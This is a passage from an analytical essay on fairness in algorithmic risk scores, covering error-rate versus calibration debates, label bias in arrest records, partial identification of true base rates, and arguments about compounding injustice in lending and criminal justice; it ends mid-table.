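In Hedden's coin-flip example, the algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50. It violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden checked from the literature, all except calibration within groups. If the algorithm is fair, none of those ten is necessary for fairness. Hedden deliberately keeps the conclusion narrow. Unlike race, a room has no history of oppression and does not influence how people behave, and Hedden allows that a violated criterion may still be some evidence that something is wrong.

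Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) replied in *People are not coins* that the coin example covers the wrong kind of prediction. You can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant over and over, so COMPAS has to predict from what similar people did. They compare a car insurer that sets your premium from your own driving with one that sets it from the accidents of people your age. The second, they argue, fails to treat you as an individual, which is wrong unless something outweighs it. Perhaps it is acceptable only if the harm from mistakes is in proportion across groups, and equal error rates might be the way to ensure that.

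The distinction is real, but the reply shows only that equal error rates could be a condition of fairness for group-based predictions, not that they are. Hedden also gives a version of the argument without coins. If people with well-calibrated predictions of recidivism or default are sent to two rooms at random, the error rates may still differ between the rooms, though nobody has suffered because of which room they are in. That version seems to work for a model trained on other people's records too. In any case, whether it is fair to judge someone by other people's records is a separate question from whether the prediction is accurate.

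Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, criticizes the remaining criterion, calibration. Its defenders often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone, but each person belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, people with a score of 8 have an 80 percent chance of the outcome whether they are Black or white, and whether they are 20 or 35. But the chance is 92.5 percent for men with an 8 and 67.5 percent for women. Emily, who is white, 20 and female, has an 80 percent chance if she is grouped by race or age, 67.5 percent if grouped by sex, and 70 percent if grouped with other young white women. Calibration by race can't settle which figure is right, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

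Hu's argument is a good objection to treating calibration as a guarantee about individuals. It doesn't undermine the claim at issue here, which is about averages. If a score is calibrated by race, the gap in average scores between races matches the gap in recorded outcomes.

Hellman (2020) takes a middle position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that calibration and predictive value bear on what to believe about a person, while error rates bear on how to act. For Hellman, a lopsided ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests a problem, possibly biased data. For COMPAS the ratio was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. But in the example of the judge who knows everyone's exact risk, the ratios are 1.3 and 0.2, which is more lopsided even though the judge's risk estimates are all correct. The ratio, like the argument from error profiles, is therefore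 weak evidence unless one already knows how risk is distributed.

### When the label itself is biased

The arguments above rely on the label being accurate. The p in Chouldechova's equation is the *recorded* base rate, and the equation holds even if the records are badly wrong. Hedden's example doesn't address this problem, because everyone can see how a coin lands.

In the earlier example, both groups offend at a rate of 40 percent, but police catch three quarters of the offenders in one group and half in the other, so the recorded base rates are 30 and 20 percent. A model can be perfectly calibrated to those arrests. Yet if everyone's chance of getting caught depends only on their group, and police arrest nobody who is innocent, a score of 30 percent corresponds to a 40 percent chance of offending in the first group and a 60 percent chance in the second. The first group would have higher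 scores on average and, by the argument above, generally a higher false positive rate. These disparities would seem to follow from a real difference in base rates, even though the two groups offend at the same rate.

The main objection to this view is that labels such as arrests may be biased, and its defenders mostly concede that they can be. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, tests of fairness based on arrests "may be misleading". Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They worry much less about biased inputs. If police over-record one group's past drug offences but the label is sound, a model that knows people's race can learn to give those records less weight for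 that group. A model trained on a biased label has no reliable outcome from which to learn that correction.

People who make this case don't accept that a label is biased just because it could be. Undetected crime could explain a gap of any size, in either direction, so mentioning it isn't evidence unless it comes with an estimate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point to predicting arrests for violent crime as a partial remedy, because enforcement seems less unequal there.

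That seems the right way to argue, but it applies to both sides. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that Broward's violent rearrest rates suggest "real differences between the two subpopulations", but those rates support a difference in *offending* only if the police catch violent offenders about equally often in both groups. People who say the difference is real therefore need evidence about how often the police catch violent offenders in each group, as do people who blame the police.

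For label bias to explain the whole gap in violent rearrests (21 percent of Black defendants against 12 percent of white defendants), Black defendants who committed another violent crime would have to be 1.75 times as likely to be caught as white defendants who did. That is a large difference for a type of crime with little evidence of unequal enforcement. For new arrests of any kind, which COMPAS's main score predicts, a ratio of about 1.3 would explain the whole gap. Those arrests include drug offences, for which unequal enforcement is best documented.

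## The case that the records alone cannot decide

Some researchers back neither explanation, because the same gap in the records fits both. Their argument is about what people can infer from records, so it holds whether or not the groups really differ.

Let p be the share of a group that truly has the outcome, s the chance that a true case gets into the records, and f the chance that a person without the outcome gets into them by mistake. Then:

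recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

The records supply only the left-hand side. Suppose they show 30 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B, and contain no false entries, so that f is zero. Here are three of the many situations that would produce those figures:

| Situation | True rate, A | s, A | True rate, B | s, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap, equal recording | 60% | 0.5 | 40% | 0.5 |
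| No real gap, unequal recording | 50% | 0.6 | 50% | 0.4 |
| Real gap in the opposite direction | 40% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.4 |

A larger sample would make the estimates of 30 and 20 percent more precise, but all three rows would still fit. Adding features doesn't help either, because the recorded rate among people of the same age with the same criminal history is still s × p. A model can learn that product but not s and p separately.

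The problem would be smaller if s and f were the same in both groups. The recorded gap would then equal (s − f) times the true gap, so the records would understate the gap but get its direction right, as long as s is greater than f. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), which applies a version of the equation to labels from language models, recommends this shortcut only when measurement errors are "plausibly stable across groups". In the dispute over arrests, people disagree about whether the errors are stable across groups.

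### Two assumptions about the records

People who build or audit models usually fill in the missing quantities with an assumption, often without saying so. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named two of these assumptions and worked out what follows from each.

They describe a decision in terms of three "spaces". The construct space holds the true features the decision-maker would like to use, the observed space holds the measurements, and the decision space holds the results. A college might want applicants with grit (construct), score applicants' grit with a questionnaire (observed), and then admit or reject them (decision). Each space has a measure of how alike any two people are, so one can ask whether people who are close together in one space stay close in the next.

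"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the construct and observed spaces are essentially the same. In admissions, it means that some combination of test scores and school grades correctly compares applicants' true ability. "We're all equal" is the assumption that every group has almost the same distribution in the construct space, so any sizeable gap in test scores comes from the tests. Both assumptions can be false, since one is about the measurements and the other is about the people. Only the middle row of the table above fits "we're all equal". No row fits "what you see is what you get", because the records miss true cases in every row.

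Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if people who are alike on the construct get similar results. If the measurements are trustworthy, a decision-maker can achieve this by giving similar results to people with similar measurements. This works for graded results such as scores, but not for yes-or-no decisions, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If the groups are equal, the appropriate rule is instead to give them equal results, as demographic parity requires, which ensures that the process as a whole does not discriminate between groups.

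Each rule can do harm if the other rule's assumption is true. If the groups really differ and a college admits them at equal rates anyway, members of the group that does better on the construct will lose places to less able members of the other group. If the tests are biased and the college trusts them, its decisions will have the same bias.

The choice of construct also affects which assumption is plausible. A college might select for achievement at the time of admission, or for potential at birth. Equality between groups seems easier to defend for potential at birth, before schools and neighbourhoods create differences. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a variant in which groups have equal potential but "life bias", meaning unfair treatment during people's lives, produces differences in achievement. In that case, the measured gap in achievement may be accurate.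 Friedler and colleagues also allow "we're all equal" to be a moral choice to treat groups as if they were equal, rather than a factual claim.

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give simpler and exact definitions of two assumptions, where Y′ is the construct and Y is the label. "We're all equal" means that Y′ is statistically independent of group membership, and "what you see is what you get" means that Y′ = Y. They define disparity amplification as a gap between groups in a model's outputs that is larger than the gap in the construct. A fairness rule suits an assumption if it prevents amplification and a perfect model would still pass it.

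By this standard, demographic parity suits "we're all equal" and equalised odds suits "what you see is what you get". Equal predictive value, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, suits neither. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can satisfy it while basing its predictions on little more than each person's group.

They also calculate how much demographic parity limits accuracy when the groups' true rates differ. A model that satisfies parity can have an average accuracy across the two groups of at most 1 minus half the gap between those rates. With true rates of 50 and 30 percent, the maximum is 90 percent, which matches the earlier example of flagging both groups equally.

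Both assumptions are extreme, so Yeom and Tschantz propose a compromise in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. A model passes the test if its outputs differ between the groups by no more than α times the recorded gap. This is more realistic, but α lies between 0 and 1, so it can't describe the top row of the table, where the true gap is twice the recorded one. The bottom row counts as α = 1, as if the records were right, because the definition compares the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction.

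In a simulation in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), researchers under-represented one group in the training data and then trained a model that had to satisfy equalised odds. When the groups' true base rates were equal, this constraint fully corrected for the under-representation, and the model matched the best possible classifier. When the true rates were 50 percent in the minority group and 80 percent in the majority, the model agreed with the best classifier on only about 42 percent of the minority group's cases. Deciding whether to apply the constraint therefore requires knowing the true base rates, which biased data do not show.

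Fairness tests that use the recorded labels can also mislead. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if labels are wrong more often in one group, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels will violate it on the true ones. The violation grows as the classifier gets better at predicting the faulty labels.

Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that when two fairness measures seem to conflict in a particular case, it is usually because of an unstated disagreement about morals or facts. The COMPAS dispute fits this at least partly. Equal error rates and equal predictive values are both easy to compute from the arrest data, but which one matters depends partly on what one believes about arrests.

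### Outcomes that nobody observes

The equation assumes that everyone had the chance to show the outcome, but an earlier decision often denied some people that chance. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists five ways in which a label can differ from what decision-makers care about. Outcome measurement error, which the equation describes, can affect any label. The other four, selective labels, selection bias, confounding and intervention effects, arise only when the decision can change the outcome.

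Selective labels are outcomes observed only for people who received a certain decision. A court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether applicants default only if it lends to them. Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. The bank lends to 800 people in group A, of whom 80 default, and to 400 in group B, of whom 40 default. In both groups, 10 percent of borrowers default. But if the bank had lent to everyone, the default rate in group A could have been anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the 200 refused applicants had defaulted, to 28 percent, if all of them had. In group B, it could have been anywhere from 4 to 64 percent.

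The bank used information about applicants to decide whom to refuse, so the people it refused probably differ from those it accepted. This selection bias makes the missing applicants matter more than they would if the bank had refused people at random. One remedy is to compare each refused applicant with accepted applicants whose files look the same. That fails if there is confounding, meaning that something outside the file influenced both the decision and the outcome. For example, a loan officer may have turned someone down because of a worrying conversation that nobody wrote down.

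Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome. If a school tutors its weakest students and many of them pass as a result, a model trained on exam results will predict that similar students are at low risk of failing. A school that used the model to allocate tutoring could then withdraw tutoring from the students it helped most. If one group had received more tutoring than another, the records would also understate that group's need for help. An intervention can also move the label and the construct in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a medical programme that raises patients' costs while improving their health. A model trained on costs would rate the patients the programme helped as needing more care.

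An ordinary test of a model will not reveal any of these faults. Developers usually check the model's predictions against labels in data they set aside, but those labels came from the same process as the rest. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that a model of how labels relate to the construct "cannot be learned from past data". It has to rest on assumptions, and developers who use the label as it stands are assuming that it equals the construct (Y′ = Y).

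### How much bias would overturn a finding

Even when nobody knows how biased a label is, a sensitivity analysis can show how much bias it would take to change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova) applies this method to COMPAS and to a risk score based on Pennsylvania sentencing data.

They considered "hidden recidivists", people who reoffended without being arrested. To keep the analysis simple, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that arrest records captured all offending by Black defendants. The hidden recidivists are therefore all white, and their number represents how much more offending goes undetected among white defendants than among Black defendants.

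COMPAS had passed a standard statistical test of calibration by race. If 4 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, it could fail that test, depending on which scores those defendants had. At 7 percent it would fail whatever their scores, because COMPAS would then have understated white defendants' risk relative to that of Black defendants. By ProPublica's counts, 4 percent would mean that about one in eleven white reoffenders had escaped arrest, and 7 percent would mean about one in seven.

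The result of a more flexible test, which compares the groups separately at each score, was even easier to overturn. In data that included more than 2,000 white defendants, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough if they all had a score of eight out of ten. When the researchers limited the share of reoffenders who could be hidden at any one score to about a tenth, the number needed rose to 30.

The Pennsylvania score, by contrast, overstated the risk of white offenders when compared with arrests. Hidden recidivism of 3 percent among white offenders could make the score calibrated, and a rate above 13 percent could mean that it understated their risk. On the score-by-score test, the apparent bias would disappear if 6.9 percent of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and their scores fell in the most favourable pattern. An agency that adjusted the score to match arrests might therefore make it a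 worse predictor of offending.

These are the worst or best cases found by searching every possible arrangement of the hidden recidivists. They show that passing a calibration test on arrests is little evidence of calibration on offending unless there are good grounds for thinking that arrest rates for the same conduct are very close. They don't show that COMPAS was miscalibrated for offending or that any extra white offending went undetected. It would be odd for 20 hidden recidivists to share a single score, and a statistical test can fail because of a difference that hardly matters in practice.

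One of the results is more robust. If 12 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, Black and white defendants would have reoffended at the same rate, but COMPAS's error rates would still differ between them. COMPAS flagged 59 percent of Black defendants and 35 percent of white defendants, and flag rates that different are incompatible with equal error rates when equal shares of both groups reoffend. This may be surprising, because the standard defence attributes the gaps in error rates to different base rates, which suggests that equal base rates would close them.

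Putting ProPublica's counts into the formulas from *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* gives the possible range of error rates for white defendants. If COMPAS flagged all the hidden recidivists among them, many apparent false positives would be correct, and the white false positive rate would fall from 23 to 5 percent. If it flagged none of them, the rate would rise to 29 percent, still far below the 45 percent for Black defendants. The white false negative rate would be between 37 and 60 percent, compared with 28 percent for Black defendants. The defence of COMPAS's unequal errors based on base rates therefore works only if the recorded difference in reoffending is at least partly real, and not entirely a result of policing.

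Some other measures become almost uninformative. When one person who was rearrested is paired with one who wasn't, COMPAS gave the rearrested person the higher score in about 69 percent of pairs in both groups. With 5 percent hidden recidivism, the true figure for white defendants could be anywhere between 63 and 76 percent. With 12 percent, it could be anywhere from 51 percent, which is barely better than chance, to 84 percent, which is very good.

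### What a bare gap is evidence for

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the same point more generally. For two competing explanations, it can be written as:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that evidence affects the comparison between the two explanations only through this ratio. The rest of the comparison depends on the prior odds, which are how plausible one explanation was relative to the other before considering the evidence.

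The top two rows of the first table both predict recorded rates of 30 and 20 percent, though in one, A offends more and police record both groups equally, and in the other, the groups offend equally and police record A more. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing the gap should not change anyone's odds. Someone who began by thinking mismeasurement three times as likely as a real difference should still think so, and someone who began with the opposite odds should keep those. More records of the same kind, however many, would not bring the two people closer to agreement.

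This may help explain why each side feels that the data support it. Suppose that, before looking at the data, someone sees a 50 percent chance that there is neither a real difference nor unequal recording, a 25 percent chance of a real difference, and a 25 percent chance of unequal recording. A large, clear gap all but rules out the first possibility, so the chances of the other two each double to about 50 percent. Each side can truthfully say that the gap made its explanation more likely, but the two explanations are still equally likely.

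Choosing between the two explanations requires evidence that would be expected under one but not the other, such as a second measure of the construct. The blood tests in the health-cost study provided such evidence, because Black patients would be expected to be sicker than white patients with the same score only under mismeasurement. The size of a gap can also help. If police could not plausibly be more than twice as likely to catch offenders from one group as from the other, a fivefold gap in arrests would be strong evidence against equal rates of offending.

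Statisticians made this argument about employment discrimination long before machine learning was widely used. *Employment Discrimination and Statistical Science* (Dempster, 1988) uses a Bayesian model to show that any statistical estimate of discrimination needs adjusting with knowledge from outside the data. *Hidden Priors* (Bent, 2014) argues that judges and juries already make such adjustments without admitting it, because they read an employer's statistics in light of how common they believe discrimination is. Bent wants courts to discuss openly whose beliefs should count.

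Without better evidence, the outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. Cofone and Strandburg can look at the same gap as Flores and colleagues and disagree only about what to believe by default. Bent's earlier *The Telltale Sign of Discrimination* (2011) suggests that the reach of claims based on statistical disparities should depend partly on how common the alleged discrimination is and how strongly the statistics signal it. Access to information also seems relevant, because a company can investigate its own labels far more easily than a rejected applicant can. That is a good reason to make the company explain a gap, but it doesn't make mismeasurement any more likely.

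### Using outside limits

An obvious worry about this view is that it could excuse doing nothing. An agency could keep a biased tool because nobody can prove the bias, or scrap a good one because nobody can prove that it is sound. Both would be mistakes, because people often know something about s and f even when they don't know the exact values. Solving the first equation for the true rate gives:

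p = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

Any limits on s and f therefore put limits on p. For the recorded rates of 30 and 20 percent, assuming that the same limits apply to both groups but that their actual values may differ:

| Limits from outside the records | True rate, A | True rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| s between 0.5 and 0.75, no false records | 40–60% | 27–40% |
| s between 0.4 and 0.75, no false records | 40–75% | 27–50% |
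| s between 0.5 and 0.75, f at most 0.02 | 38–60% | 25–40% |

In the top row, A's true rate is at least as high as B's, even though nobody knows either rate. In the middle row, either group could have the higher true rate. This is also true of the bottom row, but only barely, which shows that even a few false records can matter when a result is close.

Knowing the ratio of s in A to s in B can be enough, even if neither value is known. With no false records, the true rates could be equal only if true cases in A were 1.5 times as likely to be recorded as those in B, because 30 is 1.5 times 20. If outside evidence showed that the ratio was at most 1.2, A's true rate would have to be at least 1.25 times B's. If the ratio was 1.5 or more, the records would give no reason to think that A's true rate was higher. For arrests, such evidence would have to come from estimates of how often offending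 leads to arrest in each group.

The same approach works for selective labels. In the loan example, the possible default rates were 8 to 28 percent for group A and 4 to 64 percent for group B. Suppose the bank has good reason to believe that the refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as the borrowers in their own group, but no more than three times as often. The ranges shrink to 10 to 14 percent for A and 10 to 22 percent for B. They still don't show which group would default more, but they rule out the most alarming possibilities.

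Sometimes a decision-maker can improve a system without narrowing the ranges. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study bail, credit and health decisions in which some outcomes are missing for unknown reasons. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap between the groups' selection rates. For an existing yes-or-no algorithm, they test whether any possible set of missing outcomes could make it one of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. If none could, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

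A bank can sometimes improve its lending rule without learning whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it rejects a certain type of applicant most of the time, but has lent to 60 out of 100 of them, and 55 of those repaid. Even if the other 40 would all have defaulted, lending to everyone of that type would be right 55 times out of 100.

The bank made the 60 loans before it adopted its current, stricter rule. The method deals only with missing outcomes, so if the bank had wrongly recorded some of the 55 repayments, it would again need outside limits on the errors.

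## The case that a real difference may still be the wrong basis for a decision

Suppose a bank had good outside evidence that one group of applicants really defaults more often than another. Some legal scholars argue that this would not settle whether the bank should refuse applicants from that group, since the gap may exist only because other people treated them unjustly. These scholars accept that the prediction is accurate, but deny that accuracy alone justifies acting on it.

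### Compounding injustice

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) distinguishes two ways injustice can affect data. It can make the data wrong, as when sexist managers give low ratings to women who do their jobs as well as men. It can also change the people the data describe. Unjustly funded schools leave some pupils with fewer skills, and an accurate skills test will record that. Better measurement would correct the managers' ratings, but it would not give the pupils the skills they lack.

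One of Hellman's examples is Darnell, who wants a loan to buy a house. Employers have discriminated against him because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender that refuses him because of his low income is right about his income. Hellman argues that it nonetheless compounds an injustice, roughly as follows:

1. People compound an injustice when they take it, or its direct effects, as their reason for doing something that makes the victim's harm worse.
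2. There is a moral reason not to compound an injustice, even for someone who had no part in the original wrong.
3. Darnell's low income is a direct effect of discrimination, and refusing him for it would cost him a house as well as a fair salary.
4. The lender therefore has a moral reason not to refuse him.

Other reasons can outweigh this one, and a lender has a good reason to want its money back. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only people who fall just short of the usual standard. It has more force in another example, where a life insurer wants to charge Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. The abuse does make her more likely to die in the coming year, but Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the average rate and spread the cost over all its customers. An insurer that did this alone might lose customers to cheaper rivals, so the law may have to require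 it of all insurers. According to a 2015 article that Hellman cites, forty-two US states had laws against at least some insurance discrimination of this kind.

Darnell's lender can't easily avoid the problem by ignoring income. Hellman imagines the lender using machine learning to find substitutes for income and choosing credit history, health and marital status. But discrimination may have affected all of these too. Low pay can lead to missed bills, the stress of discrimination damages health, and men with low salaries are less likely to marry.

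The third premise is a factual claim, and a real lender would rarely know whether it was true of a particular applicant. Hellman answers that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason against refusing the applicant weakens as injustice becomes a less likely cause.

### Present state and fair conditions

People who disagree about whether Darnell's score is accurate may mean different things by "creditworthiness." It could mean how likely he is to repay on his current salary, or how likely he would have been to repay if employers had treated him fairly.

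Suppose that Darnell earns $42,000 a year and would have earned $52,000 without discrimination. A $200,000 mortgage over 30 years at 6.5 percent interest costs $1,264 a month, which is 36 percent of his actual pay but 29 percent of what he would have earned. Suppose also that 12 percent of borrowers default when payments take 36 percent of their pay, that 6 percent default when payments take 30 percent or less, and that the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 8 percent. A score of 12 percent is then accurate about Darnell's current risk, but twice what his risk would have been without discrimination.

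The same ambiguity affects gaps between groups. Suppose that 10 percent of Black borrowers and 7 percent of white borrowers default, but that 7 percent of both groups would have defaulted if pay had been fair. The 3-point gap is a true difference to someone who wants to know borrowers' present state, but entirely label bias to someone who wants to know what their state would be under fair conditions. These two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the model is accurate. Friedler and colleagues' admissions example involved a similar choice between selecting students for what they have achieved and selecting them for the potential they were born with.

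Nobody can check a prediction about fair conditions against what happened, because the fair conditions never existed. Even so, it can matter for what the lender should do. Here are three of its options:

| The lender's decision | Darnell's monthly payment | His risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse him because of his present risk | No loan | No loan |
| Treat him as if he earned $52,000 and lend on the usual terms | $1,264 (36% of his pay) | 12% |
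| Lend to him at 4.8 percent interest | $1,049 (30% of his pay) | 6% |

The lender in the middle row gives Darnell the score he would have had but not the salary he would have had, so he is still twice as likely to default as the score implies. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) describes how this could go wrong on a larger scale. A bank relaxes its criteria to help disadvantaged applicants, and many of the new borrowers lose their homes and end up worse off than if they had never had a loan.

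The bottom row seems the best of the three for Darnell, and it uses both constructs. The salary he would have earned is a reason to offer him better terms, while his present salary determines what he can afford to pay. But the lower rate costs $215 a month, which could fall on the lender, its other customers (as in Hellman's solution for Amy) or the public.

A common reply to this argument is that decision-makers need to know people's present state. That is clearly right for doctors, who have to treat the illnesses their patients have. Relabelling the health-cost score helped Black patients because the new label captured more of their present illness. If past injustice caused some of that illness, a score that estimated their health under fair conditions would leave that part out, and they would get less care. Adjusting for injustice therefore lowers its victims' scores, which helps them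 when a high score leads to a penalty but hurts them when it brings help.

Hellman's principle avoids this problem because it counts only against actions that make a victim's harm worse, and treating an illness doesn't do that. It therefore works better as advice about how to use an accurate score than as a reason to change what the score measures.

### Whether the lender takes part in the wrong

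Eidelson agrees that accurate predictions can be a bad basis for decisions, but rejects Hellman's explanation of why. They disagree mostly about the first premise, in particular about what counts as using an injustice against someone.

In an example from Hellman's earlier work, an entrepreneur opens a business near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. This worsens the harm of the robbery, but Hellman doesn't count it as compounding unless the entrepreneur opened *because* of the robbery or the trouble it caused. Eidelson thinks most uses of accurate criteria are equally innocent. A state might, for example, refuse a prisoner early release because of a personality test that predicts violence, when he would have done better on the test if he had not been abused as a child. The state would find the test just as useful in a world without child abuse, so in Eidelson's view the state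 isn't using the abuse against him. It owes him only what it owes any prisoner who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for his situation.

A test case is a neighbour of Darnell's who also earns $42,000, but because of an illness that was nobody's fault. Eidelson's reasoning implies that the lender owes both men the same. Hellman is more confident about Darnell's claim, but leaves open that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune. In a published reply to Eidelson, Hellman suggested that their intuitions may simply differ here. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, sides partly with Eidelson, arguing that the duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from a different duty.

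Eidelson's own objection to accurate selection has two premises. The first is that inequality does extra harm when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers use race as a proxy for skill, members of the group expect this and so have less reason to acquire skills, and the stereotype becomes self-fulfilling. Bad outcomes also become concentrated in the same neighbourhoods and social networks. The second is that selecting the people who will perform best reproduces this inequality, because past disadvantage makes people perform worse. Eidelson concludes that selectors have a strong reason not to rely on predicted performance alone, even if they knew for certain who would do best.

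Eidelson's argument would apply even if the pattern had arisen innocently, so a lender wouldn't have to find out why Darnell earns so little. But it depends on predicting a policy's effects. If looser lending led to enough foreclosures to make racial inequality worse, the argument would favour the stricter criteria, even though they produce a larger gap in who gets loans.

### Responding to risk with help

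In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson applies similar concerns to criminal justice, but would leave accurate scores alone and change what officials do with them.

According to this diagnosis, all prediction relies on the assumption that what happened before will happen again unless someone intervenes. A gap between groups in the records will therefore reappear in the predictions, whether an algorithm or a judge makes them. Replacing the algorithm with a judge only makes the disparity harder to see.

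The remedy depends on why the records differ. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, Mayson wants agencies to predict something closer to the harm they care about, or to stop predicting if they have no trustworthy data. Adjusting the scores would require knowing the size of the distortion, which people rarely know. But if the groups really offend at different rates, Mayson thinks the scores should show it. People with the same risk should get the same score, scores should be calibrated by race, and the tool should rank people equally well within each race.

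Mayson then argues that even an accurate score doesn't justify a harsh response. Blame is a moral judgement about what someone has done and can justify punishment, but risk is only an estimate of what will happen "given status quo conditions", which people can often change. High risk of arrest or crime also tends to result from disadvantage, which restraint makes worse. Mayson concludes that officials should offer support by default, such as help with housing, work or treatment, and restrain only the few people who pose an acute threat.

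Under PATTERN, a flag is currently a penalty because it slows a prisoner's progress towards early release, and Black men are flagged more often than white men. If a flag instead brought a job placement and somewhere to live, the same disparity would mean that a larger share of Black men than white men got help. Flagged men who were not arrested again might get help they didn't need, but that is a much smaller wrong than a longer stay in prison.

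If the score were used to offer help instead of to impose penalties, the complaints would come from people it missed. Among men who were later rearrested, PATTERN missed a larger share of the white men than of the Black men. If help were scarce, the white men could fairly object. Error rates would therefore still matter, but false negatives would be more worrying than false positives.

Mayson's main evidence that support can work comes from a federal reentry court in Philadelphia that accepts only people with a medium to high risk of violent reoffending. The judges ask participants what they need and help them find housing, jobs and counselling. Over eleven years, 15 percent of participants were arrested again or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8 percent of similar people outside the programme. But the figures come from the judges who run the court, and participants may have been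 more motivated than the others. Mayson, who once volunteered there, admits there is little good evidence about which responses to individual risk reduce serious crime.

Promised help may also fail to arrive. In a policing strategy called focused deterrence, officers are meant to offer social support to the people most likely to be involved in violence, while threatening them with tougher punishment for small offences. Mayson reports that in practice the support "tends to get lost". So a score that officials introduce to help people could end up singling them out for punishment.

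### Disputes about facts and disputes about purpose

Whether a gap exists and who is to blame for it are separate questions, though some people hesitate to call a gap real because it sounds like blaming the group. Mayson takes no position on whether Black and white Americans commit violent crime at different rates, but insists that any such difference would reflect segregation and a lack of opportunity, not an innate tendency. Someone who says that injustice caused a gap has already accepted that there is one. Hellman's principle also applies to people who had no part in the original wrong, so a lender can't rebut it by showing that it did nothing to cause Darnell's low pay.

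Several of the disagreements in this debate are about facts, so better evidence could in principle settle them. People disagree about how much of Darnell's lower pay is due to discrimination by employers, how much of the gap in repayment goes back to borrowers' childhoods, and whether a cheaper loan would halve Darnell's risk. They also disagree about whether reentry courts prevent crime or attract people who would have done well anyway.

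Even if everyone accepted the same answers, they could still disagree about whether a lender that relies on the effects of discrimination shares in the wrong, who should pay the extra $215 a month, and whether a risk score should be used to protect the public or to direct help to the person scored. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) proposes separating the procedural fairness of a computation from questions of distributive justice. Under that division, who should pay the $215 is a question of distributive justice, which no test of the model could answer.

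Settling such questions by altering the score also creates a practical problem. If the lender records Darnell's risk as 6 percent because that is what it should have been, nobody who reads his file will know that he needs lower payments.

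## Arrest records as a measure of offending

Arrest records don't show how often offending leads to arrest in each group, so researchers have to estimate this from other sources, mainly surveys. Some surveys ask people about crimes they have suffered, which works best for violence, and others ask about offences they have committed, which works best for drug use. The evidence on violence is very different from the evidence on drugs.

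### From crime to arrest

According to Zilka and colleagues, police usually learn of an offence when a victim or witness reports it, or when officers discover it themselves, as with drug possession and drunk driving. Officers who find a suspect may make an arrest, issue a fine or give an informal warning, which usually leaves no record.

The chance that a crime leads to an arrest is the chance that police learn of it multiplied by the chance that they then arrest someone. In *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023) estimate that police learn of about half of violent crimes in the United States, and that about one in five of all violent crimes leads to an arrest.

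Groups can differ at each step between a crime and an arrest. Victims are more likely to report a crime that injured them. Officers find more drugs where they search more people. They solve more cases when the victim knows the offender or when witnesses cooperate, and they have the most discretion over whether to make an arrest when the offence is minor. Differences at two steps can cancel out. If police hear about 60 percent of one group's crimes and make an arrest in 40 percent of those cases, while the figures for another group are 40 and 60 percent, then 24 percent of crimes lead to arrest in both groups.

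Risk scores predict whether a *person* will have a new arrest, and frequent offenders have more chances to get caught. Suppose each crime independently carries a 30 percent chance of arrest in one group and a 20 percent chance in another. Among people who commit one crime, those in the first group are 1.5 times as likely to have an arrest. Among people who commit five, the chances are 83 and 67 percent, so the ratio falls to about 1.2. In relative terms, unequal enforcement therefore distorts the label most for occasional offenders.

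### What victims say about offenders

The National Crime Victimization Survey asks people aged 12 or older, in a representative sample of US households, about crimes against them, including those they never reported to the police. Victims of violence also describe the offender's race as they perceived it. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, compares these descriptions with the FBI's arrest figures. The table gives each group's percentage share. "Serious" crimes are rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault. The Black and white figures exclude Hispanic people.

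| | US residents | Offenders in all incidents | Offenders in incidents reported to police | People arrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All non-fatal violent crime** | | | | |
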